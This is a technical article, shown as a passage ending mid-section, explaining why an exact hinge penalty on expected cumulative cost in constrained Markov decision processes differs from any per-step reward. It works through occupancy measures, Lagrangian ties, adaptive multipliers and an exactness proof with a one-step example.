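# Why an exact penalty on expected cumulative cost is not a per-step reward

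## Expected cost, budgets and what a per-step reward can measure

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for whatever the designer wants to keep small, such as collisions or energy use. One common way to combine the two is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward at every step. Another is to subtract a penalty only when the cost, averaged over many episodes, exceeds a budget, and only for the excess. The two formulas differ by one small function, but because of it, no per-step reward can measure the second objective.

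### The constrained problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which here has finite sets of states and actions. An episode begins in a state drawn from a starting distribution μ. At each step t, the agent observes the state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). The process then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The episode either stops after a fixed number of steps or continues indefinitely with a discount factor γ below 1, which gives step t a weight of γ^t.

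A policy π gives, for each state s, a probability π(a|s) for each action a. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in every state, and any other policy randomises. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the expected return J_R(π) is the average return over the episodes that π generates. With a cost c(s, a) in place of the reward, the same formula gives the expected cost J_C(π). Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this notation, which is standard in the field. Adding a budget d turns the MDP into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

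maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The budget limits the average cost per episode, so single episodes may exceed it. In one of Zhang and Shen's test tasks, an agent gathers green apples and should avoid red bombs, and the limit on average episode cost is 0.5. The agent can meet that limit even if many episodes exceed 0.5, as long as enough others fall below it. Designers who find this too loose can limit cost over shorter periods. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider both cumulative limits, which cover a whole episode, and stepwise limits, which each cover one time step. In their formal definition, even a stepwise limit applies to the expected cost at that step, which is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce.

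### Counting visits

J_R and J_C look like averages over whole episodes, which are complicated objects. Both depend on much less. The occupancy measure of a policy records the expected discounted number of times the policy visits each state-action pair:

ν_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

To get from here to the expected return takes three moves. Start from the definition, J_R(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]. The expectation of the reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of r(s, a) times the probability of being at that pair at that step, so

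J_R(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) · r(s, a).

Now swap the two sums. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which writes out the same derivation, justifies the swap by absolute convergence: the rewards are bounded and the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ). The number r(s, a) does not depend on t, so it comes out of the inner sum, and what remains inside is the occupancy measure:

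J_R(π) = Σ_{s,a} ν_π(s, a) · r(s, a) = ⟨r, ν_π⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Nothing in the argument used any property of r beyond its being a fixed number for each state and action. So the value of every per-step reward, whatever the designer puts into it, is a linear function of the occupancy measure. J_C is linear too, with c in place of r. (Some authors multiply ν_π by 1−γ so that it sums to one. That rescales every value by the same constant.)

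The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with a left state and a right state. In the left state the agent can stay, for reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, for reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state it can only stay, for reward 1 and cost −1 per step. The post writes the cost as a second reward with the opposite sign. If γ = 1/2 and the agent starts on the left, where its policy stays with probability 1/2 at each step, the expected discounted number of steps on the left is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which is 4/3. The agent stays in half of these steps and moves right in the other half, so each action accounts for 2/3. The discounted total over both states is 1/(1−γ) = 2, which leaves 2/3 for the right state. The occupancy measure is therefore (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), so J_R = 0 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 and J_C = 0 + 2/3 − 2/3 = 0.

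Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, but not in the action probabilities. In this process, always moving right at once earns 2 and never moving earns 0. The policy that stays with probability 1/2 is halfway between these two in its action probabilities, but it earns 4/3 rather than 1. The agent can earn 1 on average by tossing a fair coin at the start of the episode to choose one of the two deterministic policies, then following it throughout. This averages their occupancy measures, (0, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0), to (1, 1/2, 1/2), and therefore averages their returns.

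### The polytope of policies

Which lists of visit counts can a policy produce? They have to balance. The expected visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from everywhere else:

Σ_a ν(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} Pr(s | s', a') · ν(s', a'), with every ν(s, a) ≥ 0.

These conditions are linear equations and inequalities, and every list that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives the policy, π(a|s) = ν(s, a) / Σ_a' ν(s, a'). The averaged list (1, 1/2, 1/2) from the coin toss gives a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 of staying left, and a policy that stays with probability 2/3 at each step has exactly those visit counts. The blog post uses this construction to prove that, for any policy that remembers the whole past, some memoryless randomised policy has the same expected return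 and cost.

A bounded region defined by finitely many linear conditions is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The occupancy measures form such a polytope, and its corners are exactly the measures of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* contains a short proof. If a deterministic policy's measure were a weighted average of two others, any action the policy never takes in a state it visits would have count zero in the average. Counts cannot be negative, so the action would have count zero in both of the other measures too. Both would then reflect the same choices as the policy in every state it visits, so they would equal the policy's own measure. The measure is therefore a corner. In the other direction, each corner of a polytope is the unique maximiser of some linear function. A linear function on this polytope is a per-step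 reward, and every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be a deterministic policy's measure.

This geometry also holds without discounting. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when the objective is the long-run average per step, the occupancy measures form a convex polytope, the convex hull of those of the deterministic policies. For undiscounted totals, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) show in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* that deterministic policies generate every finite extreme point, even with infinitely many states. The geometry does depend on allowing randomised policies, because without them only the corners remain, and a set of isolated points is not convex.

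The constrained problem is then a linear program that maximises ⟨r, ν⟩ over the polytope, subject to one more linear condition, ⟨c, ν⟩ ≤ d. Where the boundary of this condition crosses an edge of the polytope, it creates a new corner between two deterministic policies, and the optimum can be at that corner. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove under mild conditions that with J constraints some optimal solution mixes at most J+1 deterministic policies, so at most two for a single budget. If the optimum is written as a memoryless policy instead, it has to randomise in at most one state, a result that the blog post takes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs.

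A budget also makes the best policy depend on how often episodes start in each state, which does not happen in an ordinary MDP. The two-state process shows this when γ = 0, so that only the first step counts, and the budget is 0. If 80 per cent of episodes start on the left, the agent must stay there with probability at least 3/4 so that the negative costs from the other episodes offset the cost of its moves. If only 60 per cent do, 1/3 is enough, because more episodes start in the other state and contribute negative costs.

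According to the post, randomising can be "just too hard to sell" where somebody has to account for each decision, such as in driving. But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The proof turns a graph into an MDP with one reward for leaving a chosen vertex, and sets the constraints so that only a tour through every vertex exactly once can meet them. Finding such tours is a well-known hard problem. The same question is a linear program if randomisation is allowed and there is a common discount factor.

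### Why additivity matters to a learning algorithm

Linearity has a practical face. A sum over visits is also a sum over time, and it splits at any step into what happens now and what happens later. Write V(s) for the expected return from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} Pr(s' | s, a) · V(s') ].

This is the Bellman equation, and most of reinforcement learning leans on it. It lets an algorithm train a critic, a learned estimate of V, by comparing the estimate at one step with the reward plus the estimate at the next, without waiting for the episode to end. The ordinary policy gradient, which is the derivative of J_R with respect to the policy's parameters θ, uses the same split:

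∇J_R = E[ Σ_t γ^t · Q(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Each action gets credit only for the rewards that follow it. The same applies to cost, so estimating J_C is the same kind of problem as estimating J_R.

The problem arises when the penalty is a nonlinear function of J_C, such as its square. A small increase in expected cost raises the square by about 2J_C times that increase, so the penalty for a risky action in one state depends on how the policy behaves everywhere else, including in episodes that never reach that state. A critic that estimates only what follows from the state cannot determine this penalty. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) explains that the Bellman equation fails for nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure,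 so methods built on it, such as Q-learning, no longer apply. The standard policy gradient formula also fails, since it relies on additive rewards. The paper's first example of such an objective is the reward minus a penalty function applied to ⟨c, ν⟩ − d. The hinge [x]+ = max(0, x), which penalizes only the excess over a budget, is a penalty of this kind.

How much this matters depends on the algorithm. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) argues that it has little effect on methods that improve a policy by small gradient steps, because a smooth function is nearly linear close to the current policy. The paper suggests that Q-learning is harder to adapt. The argument for gradient methods requires the function to be differentiable, and the hinge is not differentiable at the budget.

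### A one-step example

The objectives differ even in a problem with a single decision. In each episode, the policy chooses once between two actions. "Fast" gives reward 3 and cost 1, and "slow" gives reward 0 and cost 0. The policy picks fast with probability p, and the budget is d = 0.4.

With one state and one step, the occupancy measure is just the pair (p, 1−p). The polytope is a line segment whose two ends are the deterministic policies "always slow" and "always fast". The inner products are

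J_R = 3·p + 0·(1−p) = 3p and J_C = 1·p + 0·(1−p) = p.

The return grows with p, so without a budget the best choice is p = 1. The budget limits p to at most 0.4, which makes the constrained optimum p = 0.4, with J_R = 1.2. On average, 40 episodes in 100 then cost 1 and the other 60 cost nothing, so no single episode costs 0.4. The only deterministic policy within the budget is "always slow", which has zero return, so the whole return of 1.2 comes from randomising.

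Raising the budget from 0.4 to 0.5 lets p rise to 0.5 and the return rise by 0.3 to 1.5. The return therefore grows by 3 per unit of extra budget, and this rate is the optimal multiplier, λ* = 3. It is the same for every budget strictly between 0 and 1. It falls to zero once the budget exceeds 1, because "always fast" is then within budget and a larger budget cannot increase the return.

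## A weighted cost in the reward is a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier

The simplest way to bring cost into training is to choose a number λ ≥ 0, the fixed cost weight, and give the agent the reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a) at every step. This is still a per-step reward, so its value is an inner product with the occupancy measure:

⟨r − λc, ν_π⟩ = ⟨r, ν_π⟩ − λ⟨c, ν_π⟩ = J_R(π) − λJ_C(π).

Optimisation theory arrives at nearly the same expression from the constrained problem. The Lagrangian of that problem is the objective minus a multiple λ, the Lagrange multiplier, of the difference between the expected cost and the budget:

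L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) = J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) + λd.

The last term, λd, is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Training on r − λc therefore maximises the Lagrangian with the multiplier fixed. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) makes the same point about methods that add a fixed-weight penalty to make agents robust to disturbed observations.

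The budget therefore doesn't appear in the trained reward. Two designers with budgets of 0.4 and 0.9 who both pick λ = 2 are solving the same problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the required level from the constraint signal at every step, but this only shifts every policy's score by the same constant, so the budget can influence the result only through the designer's choice of λ.

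The other consequence is that cost lowers the objective even when the policy is within budget. In the one-step example with λ = 2 and p = 0.2, the expected cost is 0.2, half the budget of 0.4, but the objective is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 rather than 0.6. In the Lagrangian form, the penalty term becomes a bonus of λ for each unit of unused budget. The penalties that *CSPO* (2026) describes, which include the exact penalty, are zero whenever J_C ≤ d.

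### Ties at the optimal multiplier

In the one-step example, the weighted reward is 3 − λ for fast and 0 for slow, so the objective is

J_R − λJ_C = 3p − λp = (3 − λ)p.

This is a straight line in p. For λ below 3 it slopes upwards, and the best policy is p = 1, which has a cost of 1 and exceeds the budget. For λ above 3 it slopes downwards, and the best policy is p = 0, which has zero cost and zero reward. The optimum therefore jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ crosses 3. At λ = 3 the line is flat at zero, so every policy is a maximiser, including the constrained optimum, p = 0.4.

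Still, 3 is the optimal multiplier. With the constant 0.4λ restored, the maximum of the Lagrangian over p is 3 − 0.6λ when λ ≤ 3 and 0.4λ when λ ≥ 3. This maximum is smallest at λ = 3, where it equals 1.2, the return of the constrained optimum. The optimal multiplier therefore gives the right value but not the policy.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that, because the optimal multiplier λ* is the right conversion rate between reward and cost, one can use it to merge the two signals and solve the constrained problem as an ordinary MDP. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so if every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the constrained problem, at least one solution of the merged problem is wrong. Szepesvári traces the error to reversing an implication. The constrained optimum maximises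 the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too without solving the constrained problem. When the constrained optimum has to randomise, a whole line segment of occupancy measures attains the same Lagrangian value.

The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins zero on average whatever she does, so she has no reason to prefer any move. She should still play uniformly, because otherwise Bob could change his strategy and exploit hers. In the one-step example, Bob corresponds to an opponent who controls λ. This opponent could make the Lagrangian worse by raising λ at p = 1, where the cost is over budget, or by lowering it at p = 0, where the cost is under budget. J_C − d is zero only at p = 0.4, where changing λ has no effect on the Lagrangian.

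Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a monitoring task to argue that this isn't confined to tiny examples built for the purpose. An agent moves between a base R0 and two sites, R1 and R2. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at base. Choosing each of the two actions with probability 1/2 in every state solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

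If weights replace the two requirements, a step at base earns 1 and a step at either site earns that site's weight, λ₁ or λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the sites. If either weight is above 1, staying forever at the site with the larger weight is optimal. If both equal 1, every step earns 1 and all policies tie. The paper calls this case a tautology because the constrained optimum is among the tied policies, but the reward doesn't help find it.

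The best return as a function of the budget is a concave curve made of straight pieces, because the constrained problem is a linear program. Deterministic policies sit at its corners. A weight λ selects the point where a line of slope λ touches the curve from above. This point is a corner unless λ equals the slope of a straight piece, in which case the line touches the whole piece. No weight therefore singles out a budget between two corners. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), which sweeps five weights from 0.1 to 10, notes that such a sweep can recover only points on the convex hull of the achievable trade-offs. In a finite CMDP the sweep is even more limited, finding only corners unless one of its weights exactly matches the slope of a piece.

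Behavior can also change sharply with the weight in practice, though not always for this reason. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the smallest non-zero weight tested, 0.01, already reduced lava visits close to their minimum. With a second penalty active, the response was more gradual when the weights were applied later in the calculation, to estimates of how much better each action is than average. At least part of the jump therefore came from the algorithm rather than the geometry.

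### Adapting the multiplier during training

If no fixed weight works, the obvious next step is to let the weight move. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train on r − λc but change λ as they go:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)),

where Ĵ_C is the measured cost of the current policy and η is a small step size. The weight rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. The budget is back in the procedure, though still not in the reward. Between updates λ is just a number, so the weighted reward is additive and an ordinary critic can learn its value. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest of all.

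They tested this method, RCPO, on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25 per cent on average motor torque, and compared it with training at four fixed weights. These are the results for four of the robots, with torque first and return second:

| Cost weight | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 30.4%, 94.4 | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 24.6%, 3364.1 |
| λ = 0.00001 | 37.4%, 65.1 | 40.8%, 2462.3 | 35.9%, 1233.5 | 28.4%, 3198.9 |
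| λ = 0.1 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 13.6%, 823.5 |
| λ = 100 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 17.8%, 266.1 |
| Adapted (RCPO) | 24%, 72.7 | 26.7%, 1547.1 | 15.2%, 1031.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

HalfCheetah is the clearest case for adapting the weight. The fixed weights either leave torque far over the limit or reduce the return to about nothing, while the adapted weight gets half the unconstrained return with torque slightly over the limit. The fixed weight of 0.1, which leaves almost no return on HalfCheetah, does nearly as well as RCPO on Ant but doesn't meet the limit on Swimmer. However, the grid of fixed weights is very coarse, jumping from 0.00001 to 0.1, so the experiment can't rule out that some weight in between would have done well. Walker2d is a case against adapting, because training with no penalty already met the limit and got more than five times the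 return of RCPO.

Tessler and colleagues also give a reason a constant weight can fail during learning even if it would be right at the end. Returns are small early on, so a large penalty dominates, and the agent may learn only to avoid cost and get stuck doing that.

Updating the weight during training doesn't remove the ties, however. Suppose that in the one-step example the policy reaches its optimum before each update of λ. Whenever λ is below 3, the policy is "always fast", the cost is 0.6 over budget and λ rises by 0.6η. Whenever λ is above 3, the policy is "always slow" and λ falls by 0.4η. The rises and falls balance when the policy is "always fast" in 40 per cent of the updates. The cost then averages 0.4 over training, but none of the policies has that cost.

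Szepesvári makes this objection to nearly all published schemes of this kind, which update λ more slowly than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy kept swinging between its extremes, and Szepesvári concludes that the approach "just cannot work". He recommends updating λ faster than the policy instead, which did converge in the simulation, although he knew of no complete analysis. Tessler and colleagues do prove that their method converges to a policy within budget, though not necessarily the best one, under assumptions about the local minima of the cost. Their proof treats the policy as having settled at its response to the current λ. In the one-step example that response jumps at λ = 3, so it is hard to see how the proof would cover that example.

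The swings also occur in large problems. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker under an upper limit on its height. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. To fix this, they update both the policy and the multiplier with an "optimistic" gradient, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They prove that updating only one of the two this way isn't enough in general. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) changes only the multiplier's update, which it treats as a feedback controller, and reports less oscillation.

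Another remedy is to break the ties. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. With this bonus the Lagrangian has a single maximiser for each λ. In the one-step example the maximiser is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ−3)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, a weight of 2.9 gives p = 0.73, a weight of 3 gives 0.5 and a weight of 3.1 gives 0.27. A weight of about 3.04 gives the desired 0.4. So a fixed weight can produce the right policy, but only with an added term that depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the objective is no longer a per-step reward. The weight also has to be accurate to within a few hundredths. Lu and colleagues therefore still learn the weight, and prove that their method's final policy, rather than an average of the policies along the way, approaches the constrained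 optimum.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They train one policy that takes λ as an extra input and keep updating λ after training, while the agent is acting. In the monitoring task, λ₁ then tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on its time at R1. When the shortfall is large enough, the policy switches to staying at R1. No single policy in the sequence solves the task, but over time the agent's behaviour meets the requirements with probability one and comes within a small margin of the best return.

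### A different failure: nonconvexity

Fixed weights also have critics outside reinforcement learning. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that deep learning should stop using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. Their main example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The cosine falls and the sine rises along this interval, so the solution is the largest x the constraint allows, x* = arcsin ε.

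The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x for some fixed c ≥ 0. Their proposition is that no c yields x*. If c is below 1, the minimiser is π/2, which violates the limit. If c is above 1, the minimiser is 0, which uses none of the allowance. If c = 1, the two endpoints tie. This happens because the penalised function is concave, so its minimum over the interval is always at an endpoint, while x* is in the interior.

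This resembles the jump from p = 1 to p = 0 but has a different cause. Take ε = 0.6, for which the Lagrange multiplier at the solution is 0.75. With c = 0.75, the penalised function is 1 at x = 0, 0.75 at π/2 and 1.25 at x*. The constrained solution is the worst point on the whole interval. In a CMDP, the constrained optimum is always among the best points at the optimal multiplier, and the only problem is that other points are equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also conclude that nonconvexity is not the cause in CMDPs, because the constrained optimal value equals the minimum over multipliers of the Lagrangian's maximum over policies, even though returns are not concave in the policy.

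The two cases differ because CMDPs allow randomisation. Suppose the cosine problem also allowed a coin toss, with x = π/2 in 60 per cent of cases and x = 0 in the rest. The average sine would be 0.6, exactly at the limit, and the average cosine would be 0.4, better than the 0.8 at x*. But the two ends tie at c = 1, so every mixture of them has the same penalised value, and the penalty doesn't favour this one. Allowing mixtures therefore fills in the nonconvex region but leaves ties there.

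The argument about tuning applies more directly to reinforcement learning. The designer has a required cost level but must choose a coefficient, which sets an exchange rate between reward and cost, and usually can't compute one from the other. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs, halving the search interval repeatedly, to find a suitable coefficient for training a network with half its parameters removed. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. With an adapted multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid did, and accuracy at the target was 84 per cent, against 74 per cent for the nearest fixed coefficient. They concede that a finer grid might well contain a coefficient that works, so the comparison fairly measures how much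 searching each method needs but doesn't show that the search for a fixed coefficient must fail.

They also worry about accountability. Lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change. They explicitly exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation of a constraint, so their criticism doesn't apply to the exact penalty.

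### When a fixed weight is enough

In many problems, none of this matters. If the best unconstrained policy is already within budget, as on Walker2d, setting λ = 0 solves the constrained problem. Moskovitz and colleagues mention a related exception. When the limit is close to the lowest or highest achievable value, one signal dominates, and optimizing a single reward gives nearly the right policy.

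Some problems have no cost budget. If the cost is electricity use and the reward is revenue, λ is the price of electricity and J_R − λJ_C is profit. The designer then wants the agent to save electricity at every level of use, and should accept that its consumption will change with the price. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. They grant that a moderately tuned penalty is often an adequate baseline.

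Adapting the weight is not guaranteed to help either. Andam and colleagues compared fixed and learned weights for robustness on three simulated robots. With one of their penalties, learning the weight raised the worst return under attack from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d but lowered it slightly on Hopper, from 1,129 to 1,074. The learned versions also scaled the penalty differently, so learning the weight may not account for the whole difference.

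A fixed weight works when the constrained optimum is a corner of the trade-off curve. We can add a third action to the one-step example, "medium", with reward 2 and cost 0.4. With a budget of 0.4, always choosing medium is optimal. Its weighted reward, 2 − 0.4λ, is higher than that of fast when λ is above 5/3 and higher than that of slow when λ is below 5, so any weight between those values makes this policy the only optimal one. If the budget rises to 0.5, the best policy chooses fast in one episode out of six and medium in the others. That policy maximizes the weighted reward only when λ is 5/3, where fast and medium tie.

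## The hinge on expected cost and why it is exact

A fixed weight charges for every unit of cost, including the units that the budget allows. The exact penalty charges only for the excess:

J_R(π) − κ[J_C(π) − d]+.

The factor κ > 0 is the penalty weight. For a policy within budget, the hinge is zero, so the objective equals the expected return. For a policy over budget, each further unit of expected cost lowers the objective by κ.

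The hinge applies to J_C(π), which is already an average over episodes, so it acts on a single number for the whole policy. In the one-step example with p = 0.4, 40 episodes in 100 cost 1, and each of those exceeds the budget of 0.4 by 0.6. The expected cost is 0.4, so the penalty is zero. Applying the hinge to each episode before averaging would give an average excess of 0.24 and penalize the policy that solves the constrained problem.

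The idea of an exact penalty comes from 1960s optimisation theory. Zangwill's *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* (1967) imposes a penalty whenever a point breaks the constraints. In the concave case, this turns the constrained problem into one unconstrained maximisation, or at most a finite sequence of them. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, credits I. I. Eremin with the same idea a year earlier, and sees both as extensions of the "big-M" method in linear programming, which attaches a very large penalty M to breaking a constraint. "Exact" means that for any M above some finite threshold, the unconstrained problem has the same optimal policies as the constrained one.

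### The proof

Let π* be a constrained optimum and λ* the optimal multiplier. The proof uses two facts. First, π* maximises the Lagrangian J_R − λ*(J_C − d) over all policies, although others may tie with it. Second, by complementary slackness, either π* uses the whole budget or λ* is zero, so λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0. A finite CMDP has such a multiplier if some policy meets the budget, because the problem is a linear program.

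Now take any policy π at all, and any κ ≥ λ*. Then

J_R(π) − κ[J_C(π) − d]+

≤ J_R(π) − λ*[J_C(π) − d]+

≤ J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d)

≤ J_R(π*) − λ*(J_C(π*) − d)

= J_R(π*).

The first step lowers the weight from κ to λ*, which cannot increase the penalty. The second drops the hinge, which cannot lower the total because [x]+ is never smaller than x. The third holds because π* maximises the Lagrangian, and the last follows from complementary slackness. Since π* is within budget, its penalty is zero and its penalised score is J_R(π*), so no policy scores higher than π*.

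An over-budget policy could still tie with π*, but not if κ is strictly greater than λ*. When J_C(π) > d, the hinge is positive, so lowering its weight from κ to λ* strictly shrinks the penalty. The first inequality is then strict, and π scores below π*. Every maximiser must therefore be within budget, where the score equals the return, so every maximiser is a constrained optimum. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, give essentially this proof for any concave objective with a convex constraint, provided that some point strictly satisfies the constraint.

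Published statements of the threshold are sometimes loose. Milosevic and colleagues allow κ = λ* in their main text, as do Zhang and colleagues in the theorem behind their algorithm P3O. According to Burke, the constrained optimum is still a maximiser at κ = λ*, but only a larger weight guarantees that there are no others. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) also requires the weight to be strictly greater than the multiplier, or than the largest multiplier when there are several constraints. The difference matters little in practice, since a designer who doesn't know λ* is unlikely to choose exactly that weight.

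### The one-step example again

With the exact penalty, the objective of the one-step example is

3p − κ[p − 0.4]+.

Up to p = 0.4 it rises with slope 3. Beyond that point the slope is 3 − κ. If κ is above 3, the line turns downwards at 0.4, and that is the only maximum. If κ is exactly 3, the line goes flat at a height of 1.2, and every p from 0.4 to 1 is a maximiser. If κ is below 3, the line keeps rising and "always fast" wins. Side by side with the fixed cost weight:

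| Weight | Best p with a fixed cost weight | Best p with the exact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both methods fail in the same way when the weight is too low. When it's too high, the fixed weight drives the policy to zero reward, while the exact penalty still gives the right answer. The exact penalty also includes the budget in its objective, so if the budget rises to 0.5, a weight of 5 gives p = 0.5 without retuning.

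The multiplier need not be unique. With the third action, "medium" (reward 2, cost 0.4), and a budget of 0.4, every number from 5/3 to 5 is an optimal multiplier. The lower end is the return the agent gains per unit of cost over budget, and the upper end is the return it loses per unit of cost under budget. Burke's theorem sets the threshold for an exact penalty at the smallest multiplier, so any κ above 5/3 works, whereas a fixed weight also has to stay below 5.

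### How large the weight must be

The designer rarely knows λ*, but any policy with some unused budget gives an upper bound on it. Call the policy π₀ and its unused budget ν = d − J_C(π₀). Its Lagrangian value at λ* is J_R(π₀) + λ*ν, which cannot exceed the maximum, J_R(π*). Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π₀)) / ν.

*Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (Rajoriya, Pradhan and Rajawat, 2025) uses this bound to set the penalty weight in convex problems. In the one-step example, "always slow" has zero return and 0.4 of unused budget, so the bound is 1.2/0.4 = 3, which equals λ* here. Zangwill's threshold, as Burke reports it, adds 1 to the gap in return. This gives 2.2/0.4 = 5.5, which satisfies the strict inequality.

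The bound contains J_R(π*), which the designer doesn't know either. Any upper limit on the return can replace it, but the weight is then larger. With the unconstrained maximum of 3, "always slow" gives a bound of 7.5. A known policy whose cost is very close to the budget gives a much larger bound. With p = 0.39, the unused budget is 0.01 and the bound is 183.

The proof allows a weight of 183, but it only establishes where the maximum is, and a gradient method may have trouble reaching it with a weight that large. Suppose the agent adjusts p directly, with a step size of 0.01. With κ = 5, p rises by 0.03 at each update under budget and falls by 0.02 at each update over budget, so once it reaches the budget it stays within 0.03 of the right answer. With κ just above 183, a policy at p = 0.41 would fall by 1.8 and land at zero.

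### A game against a limited opponent

The hinge has another form, which explains why it succeeds where a single weight fails. For any number x,

κ[x]+ = max of λx over all λ from 0 to κ.

If x is positive, the largest product comes from λ = κ. If x is negative, it comes from λ = 0, and if x is zero every λ gives zero. Putting J_C(π) − d in place of x turns the exact penalty into

J_R(π) − κ[J_C(π) − d]+ = min over 0 ≤ λ ≤ κ of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

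The right-hand side is the Lagrangian under the weight that is worst for that policy. So maximising the exact penalty is equivalent to a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and an opponent then sees the policy's expected cost and sets the cost weight from 0 to κ.

With κ = 5, the opponent picks 5 against "always fast" and 0 against "always slow". Both policies score 0, and only p = 0.4 scores 1.2.

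When training uses a fixed weight, the opponent moves first and the policy responds to the weight. The opponent's best choice is then λ = 3, which gives the same value of 1.2 but leaves every policy tied. When the opponent moves second, the policies are no longer tied, with p = 0.3 scoring 0.9 and p = 0.5 scoring 1.0.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári writes the constrained problem as a game of this kind with no upper limit on the weight, so the opponent can push the score down without limit whenever the constraint is violated. The exact penalty caps the weight at κ. By the exactness theorem, this cap changes nothing as long as it is above λ*. A cap of 2 makes the penalty too small to rule out "always fast", which still scores 3 − 1.2 = 1.8.

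Methods that adapt the multiplier λ during training change it in small steps, and it lags behind the policy. Szepesvári's remedy is a faster λ, and the exact penalty takes this to its limit, where λ responds immediately. Some adaptive methods also cap the multiplier. *CSPO* restricts it to the range from 0 to some λ_max. If λ were always the best response to the policy within that range, the multiplier term would be an exact penalty with κ = λ_max, so λ_max has to be above the optimal multiplier.

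### Why squaring the hinge leaves a violation

The kink at the budget causes problems for algorithms that rely on derivatives. Burke describes a long controversy over whether algorithms should use such functions at all, since the kink can prevent rapid convergence near the solution. Squaring the hinge removes the kink, but *Constrained consensus-based optimization* (2021) notes that a smooth penalty may need a weight that grows without limit.

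In the one-step example, the squared version is

3p − (κ/2)·([p − 0.4]+)².

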